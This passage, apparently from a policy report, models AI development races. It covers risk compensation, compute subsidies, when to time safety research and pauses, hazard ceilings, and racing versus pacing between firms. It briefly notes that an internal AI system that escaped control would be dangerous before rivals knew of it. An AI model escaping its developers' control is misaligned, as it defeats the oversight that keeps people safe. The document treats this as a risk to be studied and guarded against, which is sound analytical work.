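The laboratory builds nothing if S is at most b, and otherwise chooses C = S − b. If b is zero, the risk is 63 percent however much safety work others do. If b is 1, the laboratory builds nothing when S is 1, but accepts a risk of 39 percent when S is 2 and 53 percent when S is 4. More safety work makes a catastrophe more likely in this case because the laboratory builds technology that would otherwise have been too dangerous to build.

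Aviation followed a similar path. If aeroplanes had stayed as dangerous as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would have flown, and there would have been fewer crashes. Later improvements made flying much safer because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. If the laboratory in the example with b = 1 has no use for a capability above 3, raising S from 4 to 8 lowers the risk from 53 to 31 percent, and raising S to 30 lowers it to about 10 percent.

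A laboratory can also overestimate how much a safety method helps. If b is zero and the laboratory believes S is twice its true value, it chooses twice the capability, which raises the risk from 63 to 86 percent. Laboratories therefore need accurate safety tests as well as better safety methods.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence against strong compensation. The experiment used three levels of maximum risk, and participants' unsafe choices depended on the state of the race rather than on the level of risk. People who pay little attention to the danger won't take many more chances when it falls. But the participants endangered only themselves, and a laboratory with months to plan may respond more carefully to a change in risk.

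Making a safety measure cheaper can also lower the risk if a company that had rejected the measure then adopts it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* notes that the loss of usefulness is only one predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, and possibly not the main one. The trade-off model fits a reasonable developer in a hurry, but it is a poor guide when a developer accepts or rejects measures for political reasons.

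### Cheaper compute and subsidies for safety

Governments and cloud providers can affect the cost of safety through the price of compute. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, each company buys compute at a price r and divides it between safety and performance. Its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, and every company loses d if there is a disaster.

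Jensen and colleagues solve the model numerically. They start with a guess about each company's spending, calculate each company's best response to the other's previous choice, and repeat until the choices stop changing, which means they are in equilibrium. They test each claim at many combinations of inputs and describe the claims as robust observations about the model rather than strict mathematical results.

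Their main result for identical companies concerns θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a company multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by

c^(α − θβ),

where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute. Cheaper compute leads companies to buy more of both kinds. It therefore lowers the risk if θ is below α/β and raises it if θ is above α/β.

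A subsidy that applies only to safety compute works differently. The table gives solutions to the equations for two companies whose systems can each cause a disaster, with α and β both 0.5 and d equal to 1. These inputs are invented, and A, the constant for the productivity of safety compute, is chosen so that each case starts at the same risk.

| θ | Risk at the original price | All compute at half price | Only safety compute at half price |
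|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.4% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| 1 | 17.4% | 17.4% | 14.8% |
| 1.5 | 17.4% | 17.9% | 16.1% |

The general discount is useless or harmful once θ reaches 1. The safety discount helps in every row, but least when θ is high, which is also when safety is hardest to achieve.

A company could claim the discount for safety research and use the compute to improve performance. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his summary of the paper, Jensen suggests giving a discount to companies that pass a safety audit, which he thinks is probably much better than simply changing prices. If the audit measures the risk of the finished system, a company can spend its savings on performance only if the system stays within the audit's risk limit. An audit that checked only how much the company spent on safety would not prevent compensation.

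Subsidising a single company is riskier. In the model, a subsidy large enough to make competition hopeless for everyone else lets the recipient concentrate on safety, which can bring the risk as close to zero as desired. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk by encouraging the recipient or its rivals to race harder. Even subsidising the more safety-conscious company can raise the risk, because its rival may cut back on safety to catch up. The result for very large subsidies also assumes that companies want performance only in order to win. A company that valued powerful AI for its own sake might keep pushing for performance after its rivals had given up.

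### A race in which nobody compensates

Cheaper safety has a much simpler effect in the race of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where the team with the highest c − s wins. As an illustration made for this text, replace s in the score by ks, so that k is the cost of safety. The second team can now overtake only by choosing less safety than s − Δ/k, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. With enmity e, the leader chooses

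s = min(1, Δ/(ke)).

Suppose that e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. When k is 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, which lowers its score by 0.2. When k is 0.5, it chooses a safety of 0.4, which is twice as much but still lowers its score by 0.2.

| Cost of safety k | Risk with two teams, e = 1 | Risk with five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 23% | 45% |

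With two teams, halving k cuts the risk by slightly less than half. This is because safety can't exceed 1, so a leader with a large advantage can't use all of the improvement, and not because of compensation. If the leader is ahead by 0.6, halving k raises its safety from 0.6 to 1 and lowers what it gives up from 0.6 to 0.5. It keeps the remaining 0.1 as a higher score, which is harmless because its system is already completely safe.

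Teams don't compensate in this race because their capabilities are fixed and the danger depends only on s. In the trade-off model and in Jensen and colleagues' model, companies compensate because they choose their performance, and more of it both helps them win and makes their systems more dangerous. If performance helped a company win but added no danger, cheaper safety could still lead the company to pursue more performance, but without raising the risk.

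The race with fixed capabilities is a reasonable model of a laboratory that has finished training a system and is deciding how long to test it. Over a year or more, the laboratory can respond to better safety methods by training a stronger system, so an analyst should use a model in which the laboratory chooses its system's performance.

### Using a safety improvement in an estimate

An analyst should work out how competitors would change their behaviour in response to a technical reduction in risk, and then calculate the risk from that new behaviour. The analyst should never multiply the reduction directly into a race estimate. The report should give the result alongside the figure for unchanged behaviour.

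In the case from the compute table where θ is 1, a breakthrough that doubles the odds that a given system avoids a disaster would lower the risk from 17.4 to 9.3 percent if the two companies changed nothing. In the new equilibrium, each company buys 43 percent more performance compute and 25 percent less safety compute, and the risk is 12.5 percent. An estimate has to include both the cut in safety spending, which *Notes on risk compensation* calls "crowding out", and the increase in capability, for which it reserves the term "risk compensation".

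The share of the improvement that the companies give back is easiest to compare across models in terms of cumulative hazard. With H₀ for the original hazard, H₁ for the hazard after the breakthrough if nobody changes behaviour, and H₂ for the hazard in the new equilibrium, it is

(H₂ − H₁)/(H₀ − H₁).

Here the hazards are 0.191, 0.098 and 0.133, so the companies' response cancels about 38 percent of the improvement. In the invented model with A, that share ranges from zero to more than 100 percent, depending on the contest and the performance boundary. *Information in risky technology races*, which summarises a related model, cautions against relying too much on any single model, including its own. An analyst who can't tell which contest is realistic should therefore report the result for more than one.

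A single laboratory or a group under a common rule may also respond to cheaper safety by building more capable systems, so the benchmark needs to include this response too. If an improvement lowers the risk by 5 percentage points in the race and by 8 in the benchmark, race-added risk rises by 3 points even though the risk falls in both cases.

The difference between the two figures is also useful for policy. In the example with a 12.5 percent risk, a rule that kept both companies at their original performance and safety spending would lower the risk by another 3.2 percentage points without any further research.

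## How the timing of safety work changes the risk

A developer that devotes a year to safety research can do it before its systems become dangerous, just before the most dangerous system, or gradually throughout development. The timing can matter as much as the amount of work. Its effect is easiest to study in a model with a single developer, where rivals are represented only by a deadline, the number of months the developer can fall behind its full-speed path before someone overtakes it. The developer then chooses a safety investment schedule with that deadline in mind.

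### Reasons to start early and reasons to wait

The philosopher Toby Ord listed five considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Nearsightedness favours later work, because people who act long before a danger arrives can't tell what form it will take and may prepare for the wrong one. The other four mostly favour early work. A field is easier to redirect while it is small (course setting), researchers who learn a skill early can use it for longer (self-improvement), and new recruits can recruit others (growth). The fourth, serial depth, is the number of steps that have to follow one another. If each of ten experiments takes a year and depends on the last, they will take at least ten years, however many people are hired.

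Ord recommended more work on course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, which has now ended. If powerful AI is only a few years away, the benefits of growing the field have less time to outweigh the effort. But some safety work has to be done in sequence, which is still a reason to start at once.

Deciding when to do safety work is more complicated for AI because AI can help with the research. Later systems may do much of the work, and researchers can study them directly instead of guessing what they will be like. Methods that researchers develop on weak systems may also fail on strong ones. But if safety work is delayed, people remain exposed to existing systems in the meantime.

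Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) compares the risk of deploying a superintelligent system with the risk of waiting. In his example, the deployment risk falls by a tenth each year, while the world faces a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year before deployment. Waiting is worthwhile until the deployment risk is down to about 1 percent, because a further year would then reduce it by only about 0.1 percentage points. Starting from 20 percent, that would take 29 years. If existing AI systems raised the yearly chance of extinction to 1 percent, waiting would stop being worthwhile after 8 years, when the deployment risk was about 9 percent.

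Binder treats deployment as a single event, and in his example the risk falls at a steady rate. But a takeoff involves many systems, each more dangerous than the last, and the developer decides at every stage how much research to do.

### A takeoff with one developer

Gan's takeoff model, which also underlies his model of a race, follows one developer through the takeoff period. The developer's compute, K, doubles every six months. The developer puts a share x of it into capability research, a share s into safety research, and the rest into serving customers. At full speed, x is 50 percent and s is 5 percent, which leaves 45 percent for customers.

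Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^0.5.

Because of the exponent, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The factor φ(F) is how much AI itself speeds up research, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff. Combined with the growth in compute, this makes research 28 times as fast at the end of the takeoff as at the start.

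Growing compute also reduces the time a developer loses by slowing down, because the developer reaches the later levels when it has more compute. Gan calculates that cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff from month 18 to month 22.1.

Safety research adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = σ[0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05)].

σ is safety productivity when safety research gets its usual 5 percent share of compute. The first 0.5 is the learning that needs no dedicated compute. A developer that puts all of its compute into safety research, twenty times the usual share, learns only 2.74 times as fast as usual.

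The hazard rate depends on both capability and knowledge:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard per month and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, so multiplying k(F) by the speed of progress gives a monthly hazard. Knowledge (S) reduces both hazards in the same proportion, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves them.

The factor e^(−S) accounts for a slower developer knowing more when it reaches each level. Without this factor, slowing down could only add danger, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed.

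### Fitting the model to two judgements

No one has measured the model's parameters h, k and σ, so Gan fits them to the AI Futures Project's judgements of a 75 percent risk at full speed and a 40 percent risk under regulation. He treats regulation as a twelve-month pause at the start. The results describe a scenario based on these judgements and on his assumptions about how the hazard is spread over the takeoff.

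With those assumptions, the hazard rate at full speed starts at 0.0047 a month and reaches 1.20 a month at the end. A full month at that final rate would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

During the pause, capability stands still and the step hazard is zero. The state hazard begins at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge accumulates. Over twelve months it adds up to

0.00235 × (1 − e^(−12σ))/σ.

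If E, the hazard of the pause itself, takes this value, the earlier equation for safety productivity gives σ = 0.086 a month. The pause adds 0.018 of hazard but cuts the other hazard from 1.386 to 0.493.

The pause itself adds so little risk because the first systems in the scenario are nearly harmless compared with the last ones. An analyst who thinks AI able to automate coding is already very dangerous should use a higher h(0), which would make the pause look worse.

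### The value of a month

The same reasoning gives the value of a month at any date. Let A be the cumulative hazard still ahead at full speed, w the current state hazard after allowing for knowledge, and m the knowledge that a month of the pause adds. A short pause removes about a fraction m of the hazard ahead for each month it lasts, and exposes people to w in the meantime. The value of a month is therefore

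v = mA − w.

For a pause of δ months, the exposure falls as knowledge grows, and each further month has less hazard left to remove. The total cut in cumulative hazard is

v(1 − e^(−mδ))/m.

With the usual 5 percent of compute in safety research, m equals σ. Gan's functions then give these values along the full-speed path.

| Month of the takeoff | Later hazard removed (mA) | Exposure (w) | Value of a month (v) |
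|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of pausing turns negative at month 15.9. By then the current system is dangerous to keep, and there is less hazard left for new knowledge to reduce. If the developer moves its capability compute into safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

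The table also shows how productive safety research has to be for a pause to lower the risk. A month of research has to remove more than 0.2 percent of later hazard if the pause is at month 0, and about 5 percent if it is at month 15. People who disagree widely about how productive safety research is can therefore agree on an early pause and still disagree about a late one.

Slowing down can raise the risk even if safety research works well. Gan shows that it always does when every system carries the same state hazard, whatever its capability, and advances add no danger of their own. Safety knowledge grows with calendar time, so the hazard in any given month is the same on the slow path as on the fast one, but the slow path has more months. Delay helps only if it postpones something more dangerous than the present.

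### The same pause, early and late

The next table shows the formula's results for a twelve-month pause starting at different dates. After the pause, the developer resumes its earlier path. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent.

| Start of the pause | Risk with the usual safety research | Risk if capability compute moves to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 40% | 15% |
| Month 12 | 52% | 31% |
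| Month 15 | 67% | 50% |
| Month 17 | 90% | 81% |

The pause at month 17 includes exactly as much safety research as the pause at month 0, but it makes a catastrophe much more likely because the developer spends a year with a system that is already very dangerous. The developer would do better to withdraw the system, but the model doesn't include that option. It also doesn't let the developer go back to a weaker system during a pause, so it probably overstates the danger of stopping late.

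These figures also depend on the assumptions that safety productivity is constant and that knowledge keeps its full value. Gan relaxes both assumptions for a pause in which compute moves from capabilities work to safety work.

| Safety productivity at the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Risk if it starts at the best time |
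|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Poor transfer of knowledge to stronger systems raises the risk far more than starting the pause at the wrong time. When half of the early knowledge no longer applies, the pause leaves about twice as much risk, and choosing a better date removes little of the increase. A developer would gain more from finding methods that still work on stronger systems than from timing the pause perfectly.

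The case for waiting is stronger if early research is nearly useless. Daniel Kokotajlo's view that trustworthy AI researchers could do in a few years what people couldn't do in a decade implies that safety productivity would rise much more than threefold. Suppose it starts at a tenth of Gan's fitted value and rises thirtyfold over the takeoff, with no loss of early knowledge. The risk is then 68 percent with a pause at month 0 and 63 percent with a pause at month 12. The later pause is better, but neither lowers the risk much, because even at month 12 safety research is less than a third as productive as in Gan's scenario.

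Gan notes that Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) also includes a multi-phase model in which a later pause can be worth more than an earlier one. Waiting for AI researchers makes sense only if the developer can trust them.

### Growing compute during a pause

The developer in the last two tables resumes at its old speed. A real developer might have much more compute after a year and use it to catch up. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples during a twelve-month pause. A developer that pauses at the start and then returns to its usual research share finishes the takeoff only 5.2 months late.

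This catching up can lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing, because the developer waits with a system that is almost harmless and then passes quickly through the levels where state hazard is high. In this case, a pause at month 0 lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. Slowing down steadily doesn't have this advantage, and a developer that cuts its research share to 7.7 percent throughout the takeoff raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points under the same assumption.

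But the benefit of catching up depends on the assumption that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If a developer that rushes through several advances has less chance to notice a problem, a faster takeoff after the pause could cancel or reverse the benefit. According to Gan, Bostrom lists such a build-up of unused compute among the ways a pause can backfire. Anyone estimating the effect of a pause therefore has to specify what the developer does when it ends.

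### Safety work without a pause

A developer can also do more safety research without delaying anything, by giving customers less compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares several such schedules. Each reduces the value of the services customers receive during the takeoff by 11.5 percent and leaves half of the compute for capability research throughout.

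| Schedule | Share of compute for safety research | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75.0% |
| Fixed share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8% for about a year, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% halfway up the capability scale | 51.0% |

Doing more of the safety work earlier lowers the risk by almost 7 points without making customers worse off. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the hazard. Compute is also less valuable to customers early on, because the developer has less of it and weaker models. Changing the share of compute used for safety work just once, about a year into the takeoff, achieves most of the reduction, so a regulator wouldn't need a complicated timetable.

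If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the twelve-stage schedule lowers it to about 14 percent.

Gan also works out when the developer should do the opposite and raise safety's share of compute relative to customers' over time. Safety productivity would have to grow more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff, and even that might not be enough. This threshold relies on the model's assumption that learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, so researchers learn as much from 10 percent of a small stock as from 10 percent of a stock eight times as large. If safety researchers need large experiments, their work would become more productive as compute grows, and the case for doing it early would be weaker.

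The extra compute could come from capability research instead of customers. At the fixed share of 14.8 percent, another unit of safety compute removes 25 percent more hazard if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because slower progress gives knowledge more time to accumulate. But it also delays the end of the takeoff, so customers would wait longer for the compute that capability research no longer needs. Gan finds that it is better to take the compute from customers if they could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff. If they couldn't, some of the extra compute should come from capability research.

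This result depends on how the developer currently divides its compute. If capability research at full speed uses more than 64 percent of compute, taking the extra compute from research is cheaper no matter how much customers could use. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users and internal use, so the share for research alone could be above or below 64 percent.

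### A ceiling on danger with a deadline

The AI Futures Project proposes that a government cap each company's monthly risk. That government may also want to promise that its companies won't fall too far behind foreign rivals. Gan asks whether it can enforce the cap and keep the promise when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

His scenario limits the hazard to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. It also allows no level of capability to arrive more than twelve months late. A developer moving at full speed exceeds the hazard limit from month 13.1 onward.

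Without any safety research, the last system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which is 57 times the ceiling. To divide the hazard by 57, the developer needs to raise its safety knowledge, S, to ln 57, or about 4.05. If it uses all of its compute for safety research, S grows by at most 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months. The takeoff can last at most 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety productivity is below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, even 30 months of nothing but safety research would not be enough, so changing the order of the work or the timing of a pause can't help.

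Reaching 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because a developer that did only safety research would never build the last system. Gan therefore looks for a schedule that is certain to work. He proposes that the developer put all of its compute into safety research for twelve months, while capability stands still, and then follow the original full-speed path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent, which leaves 87.5 percent for safety.

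The replay also brings back step hazard, which doubles the danger of the last system to 5.64 a month. The developer now needs S to reach about 4.74. At the fitted productivity, the learning year adds 2.83 and the 18 months of replay add 4.02, for a total of 6.84. The schedule therefore works if safety productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value (4.74/6.84). Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan's results don't show whether any schedule can keep both promises.

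Learning first leaves a risk of 2 percent if productivity is at the fitted value, and 8 percent if it is 0.69 of that value. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value of five years of services, because most of that value comes in the second half, when the developer has far more compute and better models.

A company without customers for two and a half years would have trouble paying for compute that doubles every six months. If its compute stood still during the learning year and then grew as before, the replay would again need half of that compute for capability research, and the required productivity would rise from 0.69 to 0.78. Losing knowledge is a greater threat. Gan finds that if half of the early knowledge stops working by the end of the takeoff, the schedule needs 1.07 times the fitted productivity.

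A government that is confident in the fitted productivity could choose a version that reduces services less. The developer learns for 7.5 months, then gives 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The risk is 8 percent, and the loss of services over five years falls to 4.1 percent, although customers still lose about half the value of the first two years.

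### The risk that a ceiling leaves

A ceiling on the monthly hazard guarantees little by itself about the total risk. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to 1.48, which gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The total risk depends on whether the developer prepares for the ceiling in advance or waits until reaching it.

Gan simulates a developer that goes at full speed until the hazard reaches the ceiling, and then slows down just enough to stay there. At the fitted productivity, this developer uses the whole year of lead and ends with a risk of 64.5 percent. A developer that learns first uses the same year and stays under the same ceiling, but ends with a risk of 2 percent.

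Gan also compares other rules, including compute floors, which require minimum shares of compute for safety and for customers. In his main scenario, the floors leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research and 25 percent for safety. Another rule, a lag on research models, makes the developer do its research with an older AI system, which slows progress most near the end. The table adjusts every rule to use twelve months of lead in each case, and full speed always carries a 75 percent risk.

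| Rule | Risk at the fitted productivity | Risk at a quarter of it | Risk if half of early knowledge stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 16% | 60% | 28% |
| Pause, with capability compute moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 33% |
| Ceiling, slowing down only on reaching it | 65% | more than 99% | 77% |
| Lag on research models | 68% | 87% | 75% |

The floors and the pause lower the risk in all three cases because they shift compute into safety early. The ceiling and the lag use up the year of lead when the systems are most dangerous, and they can raise the risk if safety research is weak. The figure of more than 99 percent comes from a developer that stays at a high hazard for many extra months while learning almost nothing. A regulator would presumably intervene before then, but a ceiling is a poor rule if it gives the developer no reason to act before reaching it.

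### Rules that change with the evidence

Compute floors and planned pauses fix the dates but leave the risk uncertain. A ceiling sets a maximum hazard, so the uncertainty is in how long the delay lasts. If productivity is half the fitted value, the developer that slows down only at Gan's original ceiling needs a lead of 25 months. At a quarter of the fitted value it needs 52 months, so a government with a one-year lead could not keep such a rule for long in either case.

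An adaptive speed limit changes the permitted speed as people learn how dangerous the technology is. Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) show in *Technology Speed Limits* that such a limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about the dangers. A firm may learn by using the technology or by waiting, and a regulator that doesn't know which is more informative has reason not to commit to a single timetable.

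In Gan's model, the flexibility would be useful when safety productivity is uncertain. Suppose productivity is equally likely to be the fitted value or a quarter of it, and the developer does its usual safety research during any pause. A twelve-month pause at month 15 leaves a risk of 67 percent if productivity is high and 82 percent if it is low. Always pausing then gives an average risk of 74 percent, barely below the 75 percent at full speed. Pausing only if productivity turns out to be high lowers the average to 71 percent.

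The same pause at month 0 leaves 40 percent if productivity is high and 67 percent if it is low. The pause helps in both cases, so the regulator can require it without knowing whether productivity is high or low. An adaptive rule is therefore more useful for deciding whether to extend a pause or order another than for deciding whether to begin the first one.

Gan finds that a fixed rule is often good enough when the developer only has to choose a constant share for safety. He tested 13 versions of how safety research might work, with the same 11.5 percent loss to customers as before. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also speed up capability, a share chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best share on his list. When it did speed up capability, the gap reached 5.9 points if customers could use all the compute freed after the takeoff. In this comparison,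 a regulator would therefore gain more from learning whether safety research also speeds up capability than from learning exactly how productive it is.

Any adaptive rule also needs evidence that the developer can't easily manipulate. A company could overstate its own safety progress so that it can resume capability work, or understate its rivals' progress to hold them back. The regulator would need to run independent tests on systems close to the next level of capability, starting early enough to have the results before the value of a month turns negative.

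## When competitors can watch each other and pause

A developer that sees a rival pause may be willing to pause too. Treating rivals only as a deadline ignores this, because it assumes that nothing a developer does will slow them down. A developer in the lead can also pause to work on safety, as long as it resumes before anyone overtakes it. Models that allow such responses give different results on whether competitors will hold back.

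### Racing and pacing

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can see each other's capability and change their own speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, a catastrophe can permanently end both firms' profits, and the hazard rate may grow with that firm's distance above the threshold.

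Until then, a firm earns e^(αA − βB) a year, where A is its own capability and B its rival's. Its profit grows with its own progress at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level advance at speed g once they reach the threshold, so they stay on it and run no risk. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is behind, it races to draw level, while the leader may continue for a while before it waits for its rival or for safety to catch up.

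Suppose that the firms start level on the threshold and that λ is the hazard rate above it. With a discount rate of r, the value of each strategy, as a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit, is

pacing: 1/[r − g(α − β)]

racing: 1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

Joint pacing is therefore worth at least as much as joint racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow down. If the hazard rises with distance, λ in this condition is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

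For example, if g is 0.5, α − β is 0.2 and the discount rate is 0.25 a year, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year. At that hazard, pacing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1) = 6.67 and racing is worth 1/(0.25 − 0.2 + 0.1) = 6.67. The firms are then indifferent between pacing, which carries no danger, and racing, which carries a 63 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years, because they count only their own lost profits.

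Racing can remain an equilibrium above this cutoff. A firm that slows down alone also loses business to its rival, so it gives up growth of (1 − g)α instead of (1 − g)(α − β). Slowing down against a rival that never does is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. The table uses invented values of α = 0.24 and β = 0.04, which put this second cutoff at 0.12.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Strategies in equilibrium | Risk from ten years of racing |
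|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 6.67 | 7.69 | Racing | 55% |
| 0.10 | 6.67 | 6.67 | Racing or pacing | 63% |
| 0.11 | 6.67 | 6.25 | Racing or pacing | 67% |
| 0.15 | 6.67 | 5.00 | Pacing | 78% |

At a hazard of 0.11, race-added risk over ten years is either 67 percentage points or zero, depending on what the firms expect of each other. At a hazard of 0.08, the firms would race even under a rule chosen for their joint profit. Race-added risk measured against that coordinated benchmark is zero, although the chance of catastrophe is 55 percent, because the benchmark leaves out everyone else's losses.

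The incentive that keeps a race going can be small. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead faces a rival that always races. Racing at once earns the leader only 1.5 percent more than keeping to the safety threshold until the rival catches up. In the region where racing and pacing are both equilibria, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either of them speeds up.

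Faster safety progress also helps, because the firms then give up less by slowing down to match it. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the first cutoff from 0.1 to 0.04. This is the opposite of risk compensation, and it happens because the firms can stay exactly at the point where danger begins.

However, restraint can come too late, because firms already above the threshold have to wait for safety while in danger and without growing. In the example, two evenly matched firms will wait at most about four months if the hazard is 0.11, and about 15 months if it is 0.15. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they race even under the pacing strategy.

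The strategies in the table depend only on the firms' current positions. If firms can also respond to each other's past behaviour, there are many more equilibria, and some are dangerous. For instance, when α is larger than r + λ, the firms can take turns developing above the threshold and do better than they would by pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh still find an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe by any date, which holds in every such equilibrium. A firm can always guarantee itself a certain payoff by pausing and relying on its rival's wish to survive. Suppose this payoff is 6, and that even without danger the firms could average at most 4 from the first five years and 6 from all later years. If they survive the first five years with probability q, they average at most 4 + 6q. This is less than 6 if q is below one third, so the risk over those years can't exceed 67 percent in any equilibrium.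 The published limit requires safety to advance at more than half the firms' top speed and r to be larger than α, so it doesn't cover the example with g = 0.5.

### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh account for models that laboratories use only internally by adding a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. They assume that rivals learn of a capability only when it is deployed, so a firm that breaks a tacit agreement can build up a lead before its rival responds.

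The better pacing is than racing, the longer the lag at which firms can sustain it. If the hazard is below the first cutoff, they can't sustain pacing however short the lag, and if it is above the second, they can sustain it at any lag. In the example, the longest lag is eight months if the hazard is 0.102 a year, and four and a half years if it is 0.11. Stronger rivalry shortens these lags. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the first cutoff is still 0.1, but the longest lag at a hazard of 0.11 falls to 17 months.

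Firms could therefore benefit from letting others see their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator inside the firm, for example from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. They probably understate the benefit, because they assume in their model that a system is harmless until deployment. An internal system that escaped control would be dangerous before any rival knew it existed.

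The safety threshold is harder to observe than capability. Nobody can currently measure how capable a system may become before it is dangerous, and two firms that disagree about this could each think the other is racing. The threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so they can't use a pause to speed up safety research.

### When the size of the catastrophe makes no difference

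*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Two players compete to deploy AGI, which costs I and works safely with probability π. The first to deploy wins a prize V if the system is safe, and both players lose D if it isn't. The payoffs are

first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

the other player: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a competitor deploys first or comes second, so deploying first is better once V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. The paper calls the range of V between these two thresholds the suicide region.

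If π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 100, a player wants to be first once the prize exceeds 12.5, although deployment is worthwhile in itself only above 37.5. Raising D to 1,000 moves the second threshold to 262.5 but leaves the first at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region without making anyone more careful.

With a prize of 30 and D back at 100, deploying first yields −6 and coming second yields −20. But if neither player ever deployed, both would get zero, so a player who trusted the other to wait would wait too. The paper rules this out by assuming the race is already under way and the rival will deploy unless someone else does first.

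The paper also assumes that holding back doesn't reduce the danger, since the rival's system would be just as risky. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader on the threshold avoids danger while it holds back, so a high enough hazard makes it slow down even if its rival never will. Their firms can also resume development after a pause, and the one behind keeps earning profits, whereas in the suicide region deployment is final and the loser gets nothing.

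If the two systems aren't equally safe, the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a larger one can encourage either restraint or haste. A player who thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent has an extra reason to go first, worth 0.1 × D. With D at 100, this covers the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for any prize. If it instead thinks the rival's system is 90 percent likely to be safe, it needs a prize of 25 rather than 12.5. Many developers believe they are more careful than their rivals, so fear of catastrophe could make several of them hurry at once.

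Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to be first. In the example, if the second player receives 40 percent of it, the prize at which players rush to deploy rises from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two of them together. Monitoring also helps, because a leader that knows its rival is far from deployment can take its time. But a player that sees its rival is almost ready may rush out an unsafe system, so the paper recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

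### When a laggard gambles

A player who is behind doesn't always take such a chance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can each see how much the other knows about a technology. In each period, a state can deploy a system or wait to learn more. The most powerful system it can build is riskier than a weaker one it understands well. Winning is worth 0, a catastrophe −1 and losing −e, where e is again enmity.

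In a simplified case, a laggard is certain to lose if it waits, and its best system has an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Let p be the chance that the system brings either victory or catastrophe. The laggard's payoff is −e if it waits and −0.11 − (1 − p)e if it deploys, so it deploys if pe is above 0.11.

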